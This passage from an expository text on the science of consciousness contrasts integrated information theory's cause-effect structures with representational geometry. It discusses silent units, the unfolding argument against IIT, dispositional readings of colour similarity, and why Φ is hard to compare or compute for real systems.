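| | Representational geometry | Cause-effect structure |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Responses to many stimuli | One state of one system |
| How researchers find it | They record the responses | They impose states and observe the results |
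| A unit that is silent for every stimulus | Adds nothing to any distance | Can add distinctions and relations |
| Wiring | Matters only if it changes the responses | Matters even if the responses stay the same |

The two views differ most clearly on silent units. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a network of five units in which switching one unit off slightly increased Φ. Fixing that unit off, so that it could never switch on, shrank the structure to four units and cut the number of distinctions to 14, compared with 21 when the unit was on. An inactive neuron can therefore contribute to an experience, but a disabled one can't, even if the activity at that moment looks the same.

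Grasso and colleagues simulated two networks that turn an eye towards a dot of light but are wired differently. Each has seven receptors, seven middle units and four muscle units. Neighbouring middle units are weakly connected in the "grid" but not in the "map". The two networks turned the eye almost equally well, and the probabilities linking dot positions to muscle states had a correlation of 0.97 between the networks. Grasso and colleagues did not compute dissimilarity matrices, but the middle units responded so similarly in the two networks that RSA would probably have found little difference. Yet the cause-effect structures have almost nothing in common. The grid has a single structure with 79 distinctions, while the map splits into seven separate units with one distinction each. According to IIT, only the grid could experience space.

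Grasso and colleagues also imagine scrambling the connections from the receptors to the middle units and rewiring the muscles to compensate, so that the eye would move much as before. They predict that a grid that experiences space would now see a smoothly moving dot jump from place to place, because the order of experienced space comes from the connections between middle units. If experience follows representational geometry instead, it should change little. Two patches of light that share receptors will activate some of the same middle units whichever way the receptors are wired, so neighbouring patches will still produce similar responses.

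Even systems with the same dynamics can have different cause-effect structures. Albantakis and colleagues describe three coin counters, each made of three binary units, that give an output after eight coins. All three cycle through eight states in the same way, so they are topologically conjugate, but they encode those states differently in their units. Two have the same φ, but their Φ values are 21.01 and 3.64. The third has a φ of 0 because one of its units affects the other two without being affected by them.

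Albantakis and colleagues hold that a computer's experience, if it has any, depends on its physical organisation and not on its program. If so, researchers comparing people and machines would need to examine the hardware. The activity in a network's layers would matter only as a guide to what the chips are doing, and the same network could have different cause-effect structures on different hardware.

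### The unfolding argument

A network without loops can imitate the copying pair by using a new pair of units for each step. The first pair receives the starting state, and each later pair copies the one before it with A and B exchanged. Four pairs are enough for the starting state and three steps. Each pair has the same state that the original pair would have at that step, so the distances between responses are the same, and RSA, CKA and Procrustes give a perfect score at every step. But no pair affects an earlier one, so there are no backward connections to lose when the network is cut. φ is therefore 0, and according to IIT the network as a whole has no experience.

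In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this kind of construction to argue that experiments can't test IIT or any other theory that identifies experience with causal structure. Hanson and Walker, in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), summarise what the construction shows: a feedforward system with a Φ of 0 can perfectly imitate the behaviour of any conscious system with feedback. The argument then goes as follows:

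1. Scientists learn what others experience from reports and other behaviour.
2. A recurrent system and its unfolded copy give the same reports in every experiment.
3. IIT implies that the first can be conscious and the second can't.
4. If we trust the reports, the copy refutes IIT. If we don't, we have lost the evidence that was supposed to support it.

The example above runs out of layers after three steps, but this does not seriously weaken the argument. One can add more layers, and the third coin counter counts indefinitely with a φ of 0.

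Albantakis and colleagues accept the first three steps in substance, saying that consciousness is about "being, not doing" and that a system without experience could do anything a conscious one does. They propose to test the theory on human brains and then extend it to other systems. This is reasonable if reports are reliable evidence in humans, and it doesn't require reports to be equally reliable in an unfolded copy. But people have both recurrent brains and the abilities that go with them, so evidence from ordinary human brains may not show which of the two matters.

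Another reply is that each of us knows from our own case that we are conscious, without relying on any report. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig argued in 2021 that first-person experience can't rescue these theories. One difficulty is that other scientists can use my knowledge of my experience only if I report it, and my unfolded copy would give the same report.

Kleiner and Hoel, in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), respond that most theories that predict experience from internal observations face a similar problem, because many systems produce the same reports but differ inside. They blame the way scientists use reports to infer experience, not IIT in particular.

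Their version also applies to structuralists who rely on representational geometry. The unfolded pair preserves all the distances, but a lookup table with a separate unit for each possible input could give the same answers while representing all inputs as equally dissimilar. By the geometric criterion, the table would have a different structure, but its reports would not reveal the difference. Structuralists who compare only similarity judgements avoid this problem, since the table would make the same judgements. But they must then say the table shares our structure of experience, if it has experiences at all.

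### Why should absent colours matter?

IIT's supporters can also challenge structuralists to explain why the distances between your brain's responses to red, green and blue should determine how a red wall looks to you now. When you look at the wall, your brain is not responding to green or blue, so those distances describe what happens on other occasions.

The question doesn't arise on Fleming and Shea's instantiated-relations view, which counts only relations among present experiences. On the whole-structure view, the natural answer is that the distances describe dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, when you see only red, your brain's wiring already disposes it to respond to orange much as it responds to red, and to green quite differently.

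IIT's supporters can't object to unrealised possibilities in general, because their own theory depends on them. Each row of the transition table describes what would happen if someone put the system into a certain state, and at most one of those is its current state. The disagreement is therefore about which unrealised possibilities matter.

Suppose the cones you need to tell red from green stop working while you are looking at a red wall, but the activity in your cortex stays the same for a moment. You have lost your disposition to respond differently to red and green light. It's hard to believe that this alone would instantly change how the wall looks. A structuralist can reply that the relevant dispositions belong to the cortex, which could still enter its "green" state if something stimulated it directly.

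But this answer makes structuralism more like IIT. If what matters is how the cortex would respond to direct stimulation, researchers can't assume that recording its responses to coloured lights will reveal all the relevant dispositions. A structuralist who still wants to compare only distances has to explain why experience depends on the distances between possible cortical states but not on the causes that lead from one state to another.

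### When are two cause-effect structures the same?

Two cause-effect structures are exactly the same if one can match their distinctions one to one while preserving every φ value and every relation. This criterion is label-free, since stimuli don't determine which distinctions correspond.

The copying pair shows that the criterion can be lax. In each of its four states, it has two distinctions with a φ of 1, each related only to itself. If "on" and "off" are only an experimenter's labels, all four states have the same structure, and the identity claim implies that they are the same experience. Representational geometry has a similar problem, because the four states lie at the corners of a square and the distances don't single out any corner. But the distances do imply that the four states differ.

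Real brains will hardly ever match exactly, so researchers would need a graded measure of similarity. Albantakis and colleagues predict that similar experiences have similar cause-effect structures. Neither φ nor Φ can measure that similarity, because two different structures can have the same total. An earlier version of IIT used the earth mover's distance, a form of optimal transport, which was sensitive to whether distinctions had similar causes and effects. The current version replaced it with the formula based on *p* and *q*, which measures the strength of a cause or effect. Researchers could try to adapt GWOT by treating distinctions as items and strongly related distinctions as close together, but they would still have to decide how much a missing distinction should count compared with a weaker one.

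The size of the structures is a further obstacle. A system of *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and up to 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations among them. Five units can have up to 31 distinctions and about 2.1 billion relations. Researchers don't need to list all the relations, because the distinctions determine them, but the number of candidate distinctions still doubles with every unit, and each candidate requires a search through many possible cuts. Albantakis and colleagues say that a full analysis is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units.

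Barrett and colleagues think Φ is not well defined for real physical systems, which is a worse problem than a lack of computing power. The calculation requires the probability of the next state given only the present one. In many descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, as it does in the circling system if we record just one of its neurons. We can't leave out the descriptions in which earlier states matter, because the theory requires a search through every way of dividing the system into units, states and time steps to find the division with the highest φ.

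Researchers calculate simpler quantities from brain recordings, but Barrett and colleagues say these are proxies for Φ, not approximations to it. An approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on its error. In tests on simple models, changing one setting often raised some proxies and lowered others. Even a good approximation to Φ would measure only the amount of experience, so it could not show whether two people see red alike.
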